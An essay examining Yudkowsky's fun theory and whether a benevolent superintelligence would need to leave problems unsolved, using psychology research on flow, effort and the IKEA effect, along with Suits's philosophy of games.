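# Fun theory's conditions for a good life, and whether they require a superintelligence to leave problems unsolved

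## Fun theory and the argument for a superintelligence that holds back

Fun theory is an inquiry into what would make life worth living once technology has eliminated scarcity and drudgery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the theory mainly in blog posts from December 2008 and January 2009. *The Fun Theory Sequence*, an index on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the posts, lists 26 of them and describes the whole as a theory of transhuman values, meaning what people would care about after technology had greatly extended their lives and abilities.

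Yudkowsky had already asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) how much fun the universe contains and whether people who lived forever would run out of it. He answered that a mind could stay happily occupied forever by solving new problems, as long as each problem was complex enough to break down into smaller ones and the mind cared about the small steps as well as the result. He presented this as one kind of fun that would be enough and left room for others. The page now carries a notice that the later posts replace it.

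Behind both versions lies an old difficulty in literature: writers keep describing perfect worlds in which no reader would want to live. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, the forum's reference page on the subject, quotes George Orwell's complaint that the Christian heaven, with its gold and its endless hymns, would attract nobody. In *Eutopia is Scary* Yudkowsky quotes Orwell again, this time on the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, whom Orwell found dreary because, like most utopians, they care chiefly about avoiding fuss. Yudkowsky's own diagnosis is that authors with a doctrine to advertise make its future look comforting and safe. He adds another in *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series from 26 January 2009: people judge a utopia by the moment of hearing the good news. Streets of gold and no more work sound splendid to an exhausted peasant, and may be much less fun two months later.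 (A commenter who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the Book of Revelation puts the hymns before the end of the world and leaves them out of its account of heaven itself. That seems fair to the Bible, but the heaven most people imagine still has the hymns in it.)

Fun theory was partly meant as a reply to opponents of life extension, and sometimes of progress in general, who argue that a long and easy life would be unbearably dull. People also have no reason to work for a future that nobody can imagine wanting. *[SEQ RERUN] The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, which reprints a wiki summary of one of the posts, argues that anyone who can say how a benevolent designer would arrange a world can see that no such designer arranged this one. It adds that the more complicated a good life turns out to be, the more work it takes to design AI that can play a good part in one.

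"Fun" is a slightly misleading word for all this. The subject is closer to what Greek philosophers called eudaimonia, a life that goes well as a whole, as distinct from a life of pleasant feelings. LessWrong stresses that such a life has many parts, among them love, learning, beauty and company, and warns against picking out one part and maximising it. A person who stimulated the pleasure centres of the brain forever would have bliss and nothing else. Four of the parts bear on what a very capable AI should do. In *31 Laws of Fun* they come to roughly this:

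- High challenge: clear away low-quality drudgery to make room for difficult things worth doing, instead of abolishing work.
- Complex novelty: keep meeting experiences that are new and preferably teach something, at a rate that matches how fast one learns.
- Living by one's own strength: do interesting things with one's own brain and body, or with tools one understands how to build, and grow stronger over time.
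- Sensory richness, which Yudkowsky calls "sensual experience": live in a world that fully engages the senses, the body and the brain.

### The argument in premises

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. A well-meaning one could presumably quickly cure diseases, design machines, prove theorems and write symphonies, and it is not clear what high challenge would then remain for humans.

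*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives one account of what it would take for an AI to "mean well". It proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Its first example is Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same reasoning to the whole species and to far harder questions. The AI predicts how people's wishes would develop with more knowledge and reflection, acts where the predicted wishes agree, and leaves options open where it cannot predict them. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or shut down, and not as a description of the world people would end up living in.

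Put a machine of this kind next to fun theory and an argument suggests itself. The numbered form is a reconstruction and not Yudkowsky's own:

1. A good human life needs a certain ingredient, for instance high challenge.
2. A superintelligence that solves every problem removes that ingredient from people's lives.
3. A well-meaning superintelligence would not remove something that a good life needs.
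4. So a well-meaning superintelligence must leave some problems unsolved.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If solving everything removes the ingredient, and the machine will not remove it, then the machine will not solve everything. Any weakness in the argument must be in its premises.

Premise 1 is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky makes. He offers the 31 laws as advice to authors and futurists, and "life should contain novelty" is much weaker than "no life without novelty can be good". One could also avoid the premise by altering people until they no longer needed the ingredient, but fun theory mostly rules this out. According to LessWrong, humans have no basis for any value system but their own, so the task is to satisfy existing values, not invent new ones. Yudkowsky also advises changing environments before minds, and making small changes to minds before large ones. It therefore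 seems reasonable to grant premise 1 as a claim about people roughly as they are.

Premise 3 needs a qualification, because a well-meaning machine might take away something good in exchange for something better. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky says he would choose a cancer cure from an alien superintelligence over the fun of finding one. So the argument applies, at most, to problems whose solutions matter less than the search for them.

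The argument depends mostly on premise 2. LessWrong attributes this premise to critics, who complain that if superhuman machines take care of every need, no challenge and no fun will remain. The same page responds by proposing to find out whether the universe will offer, or people can create, ever more sophisticated challenges. It grants that people need challenges, but it doesn't call for the machines to stop meeting needs or conclude that anyone has to keep problems in reserve for people.

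### Two conclusions and the gap between them

This argument can be read as having either of two conclusions. The strong conclusion is that a superintelligence must leave some problems unsolved so that human lives stay worthwhile. The weak conclusion is that people must keep some worthwhile activity, whatever the superintelligence has solved.

The weak conclusion still rules out the robots of *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story that Yudkowsky uses as a warning. The robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress, but disregard liberty and the other things that people love. A machine that took away everyone's tools would violate the weak conclusion even if it did so out of kindness, but a machine can solve any number of problems without taking those tools away.

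The weak conclusion is that for every person *p* and every time *t*, some activity is hard and worthwhile for *p* at *t*. The strong conclusion is that there is some problem *q* that no AI may solve for anybody. The weak conclusion can be true while the strong one is false, because how hard a task is for a person doesn't depend on what somebody else can do. In a good arithmetic class, for example, every child always has a sum to do that is hard for that child and worth doing, even though the teacher can do all of the sums and the answers are at the back of the book.

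The gap is easy to miss because "solves every problem" in premise 2 has two meanings. If it means that the machine has a solution to every problem, as the teacher does, then it is far from clear that the machine removes anybody's challenge, so premise 2 is in doubt. If it means that the machine leaves people no problems to solve, then premise 2 is true almost by definition, but the argument shows only that the machine should leave some activities to people, which is the weak conclusion again.

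One objection to the classroom example is that sums are worth doing because the child will one day use arithmetic, whereas adults who live alongside a superintelligence have no such prospect. This objection is right, and it limits what the example can show. The example proves that one statement does not entail the other, but not that a world where every answer can be looked up would hold enough worthwhile things to do.

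A defender of the strong conclusion can turn the complaint into an extra premise, that a hard task is worthwhile for a person only as long as nobody, machines included, has the solution. Together with the weak conclusion, this premise implies the strong one, since people could then have worthwhile challenges only while some problems stayed open. The premise has some appeal for scientific discovery, where being first is a large part of the prize, but very little for learning to swim. The strong conclusion might therefore hold for one ingredient of a good life and fail for another, so we can't settle it for all four at once.

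### Four kinds of restraint

"Holding back" could mean refraining from at least four different things, and people would lose much more from some than from others. Yudkowsky does not sort them this way, though his laws include examples of most of them. Take a mathematician who has spent years trying to prove a conjecture that a superintelligence could prove in an afternoon.

- The AI might leave the problem unsolved. It neither looks for a proof nor applies one, for anyone. The conjecture stays open for the whole world until a human being proves it, and whatever depends on the theorem has to wait.
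- The AI might withhold the answer. It has the proof, and may rely on it in its own engineering, but does not tell it to people who have not found it.
- The AI might decline to do the task for her. The proof exists and other people may read it and build on it, but the AI does not take over her attempt. She can carry on by herself for as long as she likes.
- The AI might decline to steer the result. It may give her a hint when she asks for one, but it does not adjust its hints so that she arrives at the proof whatever she tries. If she spends ten years on a bad idea, she ends up with nothing.

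Only leaving the problem unsolved satisfies the strong conclusion, but this preserves her challenge at the expense of everyone who could have used the theorem. Withholding the proof does less harm, since the AI can still use the theorem. If the AI merely stays out of her work, the rest of the world loses nothing.

The four also don't always occur together in practice. An AI could publish the proof and still refuse to steer her. Or it could keep the proof secret but give her hints so well chosen that she was bound to succeed. The secrecy would then do her little good, because none of her decisions would affect whether she succeeded.

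*31 Laws of Fun* mostly recommends the less demanding kinds of restraint. Yudkowsky tells authors to ask what the inhabitants of a utopia could do for themselves, which is advice against doing their tasks for them. He also suggests stable rules that are the same for everyone, instead of a power that optimises individual lives, which is advice against steering. He is more cautious about withholding knowledge, saying that telling people truths they have not yet worked out "is not always helping them". None of the 31 laws forbids a machine to find a solution. The closest is a remark about the poor match between what men are like and what women desire, and vice versa, where he would nudge the distributions until people could solve the problem, instead of fixing it outright. The machine would still work on the problem but would leave people to finish solving it.

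One of the laws does support more restraint. Yudkowsky thinks that a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even to a person who firmly refuses to take it. If he is right, our mathematician may find it hard to care about her conjecture with the proof one click away, and she may prefer that the AI withhold it. She would have a reason to want the proof not to exist at all only if the mere fact that a machine had it spoiled the work for her. Some people probably would feel that way, but how many is an empirical question.

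### What Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence should do

The best-known picture of a machine that holds back comes from *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions that Yudkowsky posted by mid-December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He describes himself as strongly individualistic and writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. He takes it as established that people are happier when they steer their own lives and do their own interesting work. When he tries to visualise what a beneficial superintelligence ought to do, he sees it giving the world better rules to run on, withdrawing from view, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and ceasing to exist once people can do without it.

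This is weaker than the strong conclusion in two ways. First, the machine solves many problems before it vanishes, because it rewrites the rules of the world, and in the same passage he treats ageing and death as the sort of thing a tolerable world would not impose. Second, the machine vanishes because people no longer need it. People must then deal with any problems that arise, but he does not claim that the machine leaves in order to keep those problems open for them.

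Yudkowsky also does not present this picture as a requirement. He calls it "only the thought of my mind that is merely human" and believes he must not program any such consideration directly into an AI. Under CEV, programmers are supposed to build a procedure that finds out what humanity would want, and their own ideas of a good life, presumably including fun theory, get no special place in it. Hanson replied in the comments that a preference for the output of an elaborate procedure is still somebody's preference, and that many people would regard having it imposed on them as an act of war. Whoever is right, Yudkowsky's scenario is evidence of what he hoped a superintelligence would do, not of what he thought it must do.

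Yudkowsky came closer to the strong conclusion in 2004, towards the end of the CEV paper, where he guesses that humanity would want the machine to apply emergency first aid to civilisation, but not to do humanity's work for it or decide its future. A guess about what people would want doesn't establish what their lives need. He also makes it while answering a technical question about how detailed the prediction of human wishes has to be, and the idea appeals partly because first aid requires less detail. The phrase "not do humanity's work" also leaves unclear whether the machine must leave problems unsolved, since it could have every solution stored and still leave the work to people.

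Another answer in the same paper gives an argument for restraint that doesn't depend on fun. Yudkowsky suspects that it would hurt people if the machine argued with them, or even showed them its reasoning, and he thinks they should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day ask what they would conclude on reflection and find that their only remaining way to reflect was to ask the machine. A procedure that extrapolates human thinking would then have no human thinking to start from. This looks like a better reason for restraint than most, since the machine can't get around it by being cleverer, but it applies to moral and philosophical questions and gives no reason to leave a conjecture in number theory unsolved. Even on moral and philosophical questions, he recommends that the machine keep quiet, which doesn't require it to leave them unsolved.

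Some of his readers make more sweeping statements. One commenter on *High Challenge* insisted that AIs should not do everything for people, who might otherwise as well curl up and die. But an AI could solve every problem and still not do everything, if it left some of the work to people.

Later work on the same question also leans towards the weak conclusion. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* offers a series of solutions for people with increasingly strict standards of what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres could spend eternity with the great books, with a mind improved to appreciate them, and no problem would have to be left unsolved. Support for the strong conclusion has to come from people with the strictest standards, who feel that a task is only pretend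 once a machine could have done it for them.

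## High challenge and what makes effort worthwhile

Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* (December 2008) begins with a familiar prophecy that machines will do all the work, even engineering, while people own the capital. People won't be bored, according to the prophecy, because they will have much better computer games than today's. But even a good game contains tasks that take effort, so people will want programs that help them play or take over when they get stuck. One programmer would then be making the game harder while another made it easier, which seems wasteful. If players want gold and experience points, it seems better to make the game easier so that they get them faster. Yudkowsky follows this reasoning until people are staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN", or perhaps building a robot to do that too.

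Each step in this story saves some effort, which is sensible if effort is only a means to a result. The ending is absurd because players never wanted the gold for itself. One commenter objected to the idea that more gold per hour means more fun, saying that the numbers in the computer are worth nothing and that the point of playing is to get better at it. The prophet makes the same mistake about work in general by valuing it only for its results.

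Yudkowsky's remedy, which he later repeated in his laws of fun, is to remove low-quality work to make way for high-quality work. He doesn't define either kind. Another commenter defined work as anything a person would rather have someone or something else do, such as cleaning a toilet, and concluded that we should get rid of it. That seems a good definition of low-quality work. High-quality work would then be whatever a person would mind losing even if somebody else produced the same result for free. The boundary differs from person to person, since some people love ironing, so a machine couldn't draw it by looking at the tasks alone.

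### End states and processes

The remedy relies on the difference between valuing an end state and valuing what happens over time. Filling a treasure chest is a goal that people can finish. Yudkowsky thinks that no such goal can give a life meaning in the long run, and that people need goals that are "good to pursue and not just good to satisfy". In his terms, they should look for value in four-dimensional states, with time as the fourth dimension, rather than in three-dimensional ones.

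Suppose the world passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ. Someone who values only the end state ranks histories by a function *V*(*s*ₜ). Someone who values a process ranks them by a function *U*(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) of the whole history. *V* is a special case of *U*, so a person who values processes can still care how they end. The difference appears when two histories end in the same state. If one woman walks up a mountain and another takes the cable car, their arrivals at the summit rank equally under *V*, but the walk can rank higher under *U*.

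One commenter doubted that this makes any difference. Memories are physical, so a woman who remembers the climb ends up in a different state from one who remembers the cable car. A valuation of end states that included memories could then do everything Yudkowsky wants. This works as long as the memories are true. But if some future brain surgery gave the cable-car passenger a perfect false memory of climbing, along with the aching legs, the two women would end up in the same state, and the valuation would have to rate them equally. Anyone who still thinks the first woman had the better morning must value the process, as must anyone who prefers living a life to having a convincing memory of one.

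Someone could, however, value a process that doesn't involve doing anything, such as an endless stream of pleasant experience. Yudkowsky asks why the process should be one of trying to do things. He points out that the brain goes on solving problems even when its owner lies in bed, but his main answer is that he would not prefer to be a passive experiencer and doesn't want to change his nature in that direction. He grants that human nature by itself justifies nothing, and appeals instead to what people, being human, wish they were. This won't persuade a reader who does wish for passive bliss. That many people share his preference may still be enough for deciding what a superintelligence should do, since a well-meaning one would have to respect the preference in those people.

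### The cancer cure

Some results matter more than any process of reaching them. Yudkowsky, for example, would accept a cure for cancer from an alien superintelligence. He imagines the cure being offered for thirty dollars to someone who has worked on one for twenty years, learning new skills and making friends along the way. His advice is to "shut up and take it", because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun that other people could have in solving the problem. Curing cancer is an end-state goal, because people want the disease to be gone and place little value on the process of getting there. He says it is worth pursuing now but is not a plausible goal for a galactic civilisation.

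This exception greatly limits the strong conclusion. By Yudkowsky's standard, a superintelligence may leave a problem unsolved only if nobody suffers as a result. This rules out disease and hunger, and probably ageing and much of engineering. It also rules out some problems that look harmless, because their solutions can have unexpected uses. For example, a theorem in number theory may turn out to protect bank accounts, so leaving it unproved could leave them exposed. Defenders of the strong conclusion therefore have to show that a good life requires open problems whose solutions nobody badly needs.

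Yudkowsky compares fun with suffering but doesn't say how to weigh fun against mild inconvenience, so a superintelligence might still have reason to leave minor problems unsolved. If a solution would save everybody ten minutes a year, the pleasure of looking for it could be worth more than the time saved.

The exception also takes less away from the researcher than it might seem. A machine could treat every patient without revealing how the treatment works, and she could go on looking for the mechanism. This would withhold an answer without leaving the problem unsolved. One of Yudkowsky's commenters similarly suggested leaving the important goals to "our AI buddies" and enjoying the journeys, such as baking fruitcakes. Yudkowsky would probably want more, since he ends the post by insisting that there be a destination as well as a journey, and a traveller to make it.

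### What a running race requires

In Yudkowsky's phrase, a worthwhile challenge needs true effort, true victory and true experience. In his example of a race along a track, the other runners must be real, and you must have a real chance to win or lose. You must run with your own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win". You must also consciously experience the race, so a process that simulated it trillions of times a second without anyone experiencing it would be no substitute. He had argued earlier that a person can reasonably care whether their partner is a human being or a very realistic chatbot, even if they could never find out. He applies the same reasoning to challenges, so a race that only feels real does not qualify.

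For the race to be worthwhile, its difficulty must match the runner's ability, the runner must have a real chance of failing, no outside agent can pick the winner, and the effort must be the runner's own. A machine could violate any of these four conditions. Yudkowsky doesn't list matched difficulty among his requirements, but it follows from the chance to win or lose, since a runner can't lose to toddlers or beat cheetahs. The table lists the conditions alongside the four kinds of restraint and marks where the machine must hold back to preserve each condition.

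| Condition | Leave the problem unsolved | Withhold the answer | Not do the task for the person | Not steer the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty matched to skill | No | No | Yes | No |
| A real chance of failing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No outside agent picks the winner | No | No | No | Yes |
| One's own effort | No | No | Yes | No |

Whether a task is suitably difficult depends on who attempts it, so a machine that can outrun everybody doesn't change how hard a race is for the people running it. Involving the machine more may even help, since it could match each runner with rivals of about the same speed, much as chess clubs use ratings to pair players. This matching isn't steering as long as the machine doesn't then interfere in the race.

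The chance of failing matters a lot to some people. For one commenter on the post, the possibility of failure was enough, while another said that a game is no fun unless you fail repeatedly before getting good at it. A machine would take away a tired runner's chance of failing if it carried her over the finish line, but not merely by being able to.

A puzzle is a slightly harder case than a race because it has a solution, and reading that solution out to someone ends their attempt. But the machine only has to avoid telling people who are still trying and haven't asked. It can publish the solution for everyone else.

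When Yudkowsky rules out an outside agent, he means an external optimising process that explicitly chose you to win, not physical determinism. Suppose a superintelligence sets the date of a race and can predict who will win in the rain and who will win in the sun. Predicting the winner is harmless, but if it picks the date to suit one runner, it has picked the winner, even if everybody runs honestly. It would have to fix the rules without regard to whom they favour. Even then, the winner's victory should depend on her running, so that she would have lost if she had run badly.

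Yudkowsky remarks that nobody designs their own leg muscles, so a race between robot cars is a purer contest between the designers. Several readers objected that nobody designs their own brain either, and he replied that he had said "purer", not "pure". Either way, a runner still does the running herself, even though evolution built her legs.

### Results that include their means

None of the conditions requires a superintelligence to leave a problem unsolved. A sceptic might say that using a race as the example guarantees this conclusion. Winning a race means finishing first by running, so a machine could not do it for someone else. But a machine could produce a cure or a proof without that person's effort. If the machine already has a cure, a researcher might find one by her own effort, against real odds, and still feel that she had changed nothing.

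The sceptic is right about the difference, but it narrows the strong conclusion further. Where the means are part of the result, even a superintelligent machine can't supply the result, so no problem has to be left unsolved for the runner's sake. Where the result matters a great deal and can be reached another way, Yudkowsky's advice about the cancer cure applies. The strong conclusion can therefore be supported only by results that machines could deliver and that people very much want to reach themselves, but that nobody suffers for lacking. Perhaps the best candidate is the proof of a conjecture with no practical use.

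Mountaineering clearly belongs with the race. Even if a helicopter landed on a certain peak every hour, the climber's challenge would still meet all four conditions: the route is hard for her, she may have to turn back, nobody arranges her success, and she does the climbing. She wants to reach the summit by climbing, so she has no reason to take the helicopter.

Real climbers seem to think this way. Educated Guesswork, a blog, recounts that the first people to climb Everest took every advantage they could get, including bottled oxygen and teams of porters. When climbers had better techniques and knew the mountain better, some of them looked for ways to make it harder again. Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed it without supplementary oxygen in 1978, and in 1980 Messner went alone, again without oxygen. The easier methods were still there and they chose not to use them. (Both climbs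 were also celebrated firsts, and somebody who repeats them today has to do without that part of the reward.)

### Flow and matched difficulty

Psychologists have studied matched difficulty extensively. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used "flow" to mean complete absorption in an activity that people enjoy for its own sake. He predicted that it occurs when a task's challenge balances the person's skill, and later versions of the theory add that both should be high. *The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow* (Fong, Zaleski and Leach, 2015) combined 28 studies of how this balance relates to flow and intrinsic motivation. The meta-analysis supported balance, clear goals and a sense of control as conditions of flow. A person can have all three even when a machine does the same task better.

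Flow depends on more than a balance between challenge and skill. Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, objected to defining flow in terms of challenge and skill, because this makes it hard to test whether they produce flow. In three studies they measured the components of the experience instead. They found only partial support for the predicted link between balance and flow, and the link varied with how important people thought the activity was. This complicates applying flow research to a world with a superintelligence, where many activities might come to seem less important.

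Lower stakes may also make people bolder. The educational website Pursuit of Happiness summarises an experiment in which participants chose more challenging activities when researchers presented the activities as games rather than as tests or assignments.

Researchers measure flow in many different ways. *Advancing our understanding of psychological flow*, a review of 236 sources from 2012 to 2019, counted 108 flow-related constructs and 141 instruments for measuring them. The applied studies mostly linked flow to well-being, but they were inconsistent in approach and largely correlational. Even with better questionnaires, we could learn something about true experience from flow research but very little about true victory, because a runner in a rigged race might experience flow in full as long as nobody told her it was rigged.

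### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, tested whether people value things more for having made them. In one experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain storage box or inspected a finished one, then bid for the box. They knew the experimenters would draw a random price and sell the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least that much, so nobody gained by bidding less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. The boxes were identical and couldn't be customized, so a better fit to the builders' tastes doesn't explain their higher bids.

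In another experiment, volunteers folded paper frogs and cranes and bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people offered 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders. The amateurs apparently thought their work was worth what they bid, because when 14 more students guessed what an average student would bid for the crane they had folded, their guesses were as high as their own bids.

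The researchers then tested what happens when the work is undone or left unfinished. They put 118 students in pairs, gave each student a Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces, and let each bid on both sets. Students who had built their set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Those who had built their set and taken it apart again bid 43 and 29 cents, and those who had received a ready-made set bid 32 and 26. Only the first group's gap was statistically significant. In a last experiment with 39 students, those who had finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those the researchers had stopped two steps before the end bid 59 cents, although they had all the parts and could easily have finished it.

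The Lego result gives the weak conclusion some support, because the builders placed special value on their own set even though they could see a comparable one across the table. But a fellow student had made that other set, and it may be harder to feel proud of a paper crane when a machine can fold a million perfect ones.

The unfinished boxes are better evidence for restraint. If people value work mainly when they complete it, a machine that takes over near the end could remove much of the work's value, even if it does only the last two steps. This is a reason for the machine not to take over a task someone is in the middle of, but it doesn't easily justify leaving the task undone everywhere. The result is also a slight problem for fun theory, because Yudkowsky wants a real chance of failure, and these experiments suggest that people may value their unsuccessful work much less. The finding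 that effort adds value is little help to a mathematician who fails for ten years, so a good challenge presumably needs a chance of failure that people can live with.

### The effort paradox

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018), a broader review, sets results like these beside extensive evidence that people and animals avoid effort. Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more work for the same reward, and people will accept a smaller reward to escape a demanding task. Yet people also like a group better if they had to struggle to join it, and some choose to run marathons. Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether people value effort itself or only what it produces, and they find more support for valuing what it produces. Their evidence for valuing effort itself includes mountaineers who say they prize their sport because it is arduous, though the researchers admit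 this is anecdotal.

They also give a formula for the choice. Simplified to one possible result, and with both sources of value included, it comes to this:

EV(*e*) = *p*(*e*) × *V* × (1 + *we*) + *R*(*e*) − *C*(*e*)

Here *e* is the amount of effort, *p*(*e*) is the chance of getting the result with that effort, and *V* is the result's ordinary value. The weight *w* measures how much more valuable the result becomes to someone because they worked for it. *R*(*e*) and *C*(*e*) are the pleasure and the burden of the effort itself.

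If a superintelligence delivers the result whatever the person does, *p*(*e*) is 1 for every *e*, and trying harder doesn't improve the odds. If the person also feels that the result owes nothing to them, *w* drops to zero and the formula becomes *V* + *R*(*e*) − *C*(*e*). Effort is then worthwhile only for someone whose enjoyment of it outweighs its burden, so the climber carries on and the person who cared only for products stops. That is a serious loss if products are most of what people value in effort, but it comes from delivering the result to that person regardless of what they do. If the machine knows how to produce the result but lets the person decline delivery, the person still controls *p*(*e*).

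The evidence conflicts on whether people would in fact decline the helicopter. Inzlicht and colleagues report that animals of many species will work for food even when the same food is available for free, which is the closest laboratory parallel to declining it. They also report that people give more to charity when the fundraising is hard, such as a five-mile run instead of a picnic, but are less willing to join the hard event when there is an obvious, easy way to raise money for the same cause. They say that effort feels meaningless when there is an obvious effortless alternative. Money is equally useful to a charity however it is raised, so this doesn't show that a helicopter would ruin climbing, but it does suggest that a superintelligence should avoid making the easy way too obvious.

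More recent work has mostly refined the paradox. In *Effort paradox redux*, a later chapter, Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders maintain that people avoid effort as burdensome but also pursue it. André et al. (2026), in *Do people really avoid effort?*, re-examine the old principle of least effort by considering effort's drawbacks and benefits. Researchers describing a similar review in Neuroscience News say that people prefer the easier path only when the rewards are strictly equal, and stop preferring it once the benefits justify the work. They add that children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy, and that busy people are happier than idle ones even when forced to be busy.

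This is good news about human nature, but a superintelligence could create the exception by offering everyone the same result without the work. The rewards would then be equal, and people may well take the easy path.

They may also regret it. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) studied how effort affects the value people put on outcomes, and the effect appears to depend heavily on timing. According to Jawbreaker's *Decoding the Effort Paradox*, a podcast summary of the research, people value a thing more after they have worked hard for it, but it seems hardly worth having while the work is still ahead. If a machine asked people beforehand whether they wanted to be spared a difficult task, they would therefore say yes too often.

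These findings may not tell us much about a whole life. Norton and colleagues worked mostly with students aged about twenty, who spent a short time on a small object and bid less than $1.50 for it on average. Flow studies concern episodes of absorption, and a person could have thousands of these and still think, at eighty, that they had wasted their time. Everybody in these experiments also came from a world in which effort is usually rewarded, which may be part of why they value it at all. Inzlicht and colleagues describe "learned industriousness", in which rats and children rewarded for hard work go on to work harder at unrelated tasks because they have come to associate effort with reward. They leave open whether effort means less to people whose efforts are seldom rewarded. A child who grew up with machines that supplied every reward on request might never learn to like hard work, even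 if the world were still full of unsolved problems.

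## Games and chosen difficulty when nothing needs doing

If machines have cured the diseases, built the houses and proved most of the theorems, people who love hard work still need something to work at. Games are the obvious place to look, because players create the difficulty themselves. If this kind of difficulty is good enough, people can satisfy the weak conclusion without anybody leaving a problem unsolved.

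People worldwide spent over $109 billion on video games in 2017, according to *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (Hurka, 2019). That doesn't show that games are worth building a life around, since people also spend a lot on cigarettes. To judge whether they are, it helps to know what a game is, and many philosophers have doubted that anyone could define the word. Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his chief example of a word with no definition, whose instances resemble one another only as members of a family do.

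### Suits's definition

Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, thought a definition was possible. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue starring the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work and then dies in the winter. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and his longer definition has three main parts ("lusory" comes from the Latin for play):

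- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that one can describe, and bring about, apart from the game.
- The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient means of reaching that goal.
- The lusory attitude is the players' acceptance of the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

In golf, the prelusory goal is for a ball to end up in a hole in the ground. The efficient way is to carry the ball there and drop it in. The rules forbid this and make the golfer hit the ball with clubs from wherever it lies, and she accepts them because she wants to play golf. In the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka illustrates the third part, accepting the rules in order to play, by contrast with a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer also uses inefficient means, but he isn't playing, because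 he would gladly stop using them.

Runners in a footrace likewise want to cross a line before the others, and they could get there sooner by cutting across the infield, but the rules forbid it. The game scholar Jesper Juul objected that somebody could always set up a race that allows cutting across, so that the runners use the most efficient means. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, replies that this would only be a shorter race with its own rules, which might forbid riding bicycles or setting bear traps for opponents.

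Suits also uses the term "lusory goal" for the part of a game that a machine can't supply on a player's behalf. A robot can put any number of balls into holes, but the lusory goal is to get them there within the rules. In a talk five years after the book came out, he imagined a football team that saves labour by killing its opponents as they come onto the field and then scoring whenever it likes. By solving all its problems this way, the team has stopped playing football.

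By this definition, any goal can become a game, however easily a machine reaches it, if the easy ways to reach it are forbidden and some people accept the restriction. *31 Laws of Fun* ends with similar advice to novelists: life will never become boringly easy for characters who can make things difficult for each other.

### A utopia of games

Besides defining games, Suits argued that they would be the main occupation of a perfect world. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude" Essential for Playing* (2026) quotes his opening argument, which is about prudence. Prudence means giving up something good, such as leisure, only when this is necessary to get something better, such as survival. A prudent person also wants to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, so on this view people work in order to stop having to work. Prudence would succeed completely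 in a world where nobody had to sacrifice anything, and in that world there would be no prudent actions left to take.

Suits then supposes that technology has reached this point. People travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it. One of them could order a house by telepathy but decides to build it by carpentry because that takes more skill. Others research scientific questions whose answers are already available. The builder and the researchers have adopted unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the activity, so by Suits's definition they are playing games, even though their ancestors did the same things for a living.

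Suits concluded that game-playing is the supreme good. Hurka finds the arguments for this unpersuasive and thinks many other activities and states have comparable value. Fun theory fits his view, since it counts love, beauty and company among the parts of a good life, and none of these is a game. But the weak conclusion requires only that games can be hard and worthwhile, a more modest claim that Hurka defends in detail.

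### Why difficulty might be good

Hurka limits his defence to good games, which are difficult without being impossible. Rock, paper, scissors satisfies Suits's definition of a game, because it forbids waiting to see the other player's hand, but it isn't very difficult, and Hurka doesn't claim it has much value.

Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficult activities are good in themselves. First, difficulty seems to be what makes something an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it difficult, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. The second reason comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates people's brains to give them the pleasure of any activity they like. People connected to it may think they are climbing Everest, but they aren't achieving any goal. Hurka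 concludes that it is good to be connected to reality, both by knowing truths about the world and by achieving goals in it.

He then offers a simple model of how much an achievement is worth. Each goal that a person achieves, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. If *n*(*g*) is the number of goals that serve goal *g*, directly or indirectly, the total is

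Value = Σ (1 + *n*(*g*)), summed over every goal *g* achieved.

Suppose a climber reaches a summit by way of two camps, and reaches each camp by completing two difficult stages. The four stages count for one unit each, the two camps for three each, and the summit for seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would be worth only seven, and a helicopter ride to the summit might be worth one. Hurka presents the numbers as artificial, and he would also add value for variety and precision. Still, the example shows how a process can have value that doesn't depend on what it leads to.

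In his model, an unachieved goal doesn't count, so a climber who reaches both camps but turns back below the summit loses seven units and keeps ten. She has still achieved far more than the passenger. Likewise, if the mathematician who fails for ten years proved some useful lemmas on the way, her work still has some value. A machine that takes over the earlier stages reduces the value of the climb, even if it leaves the last step to the climber.

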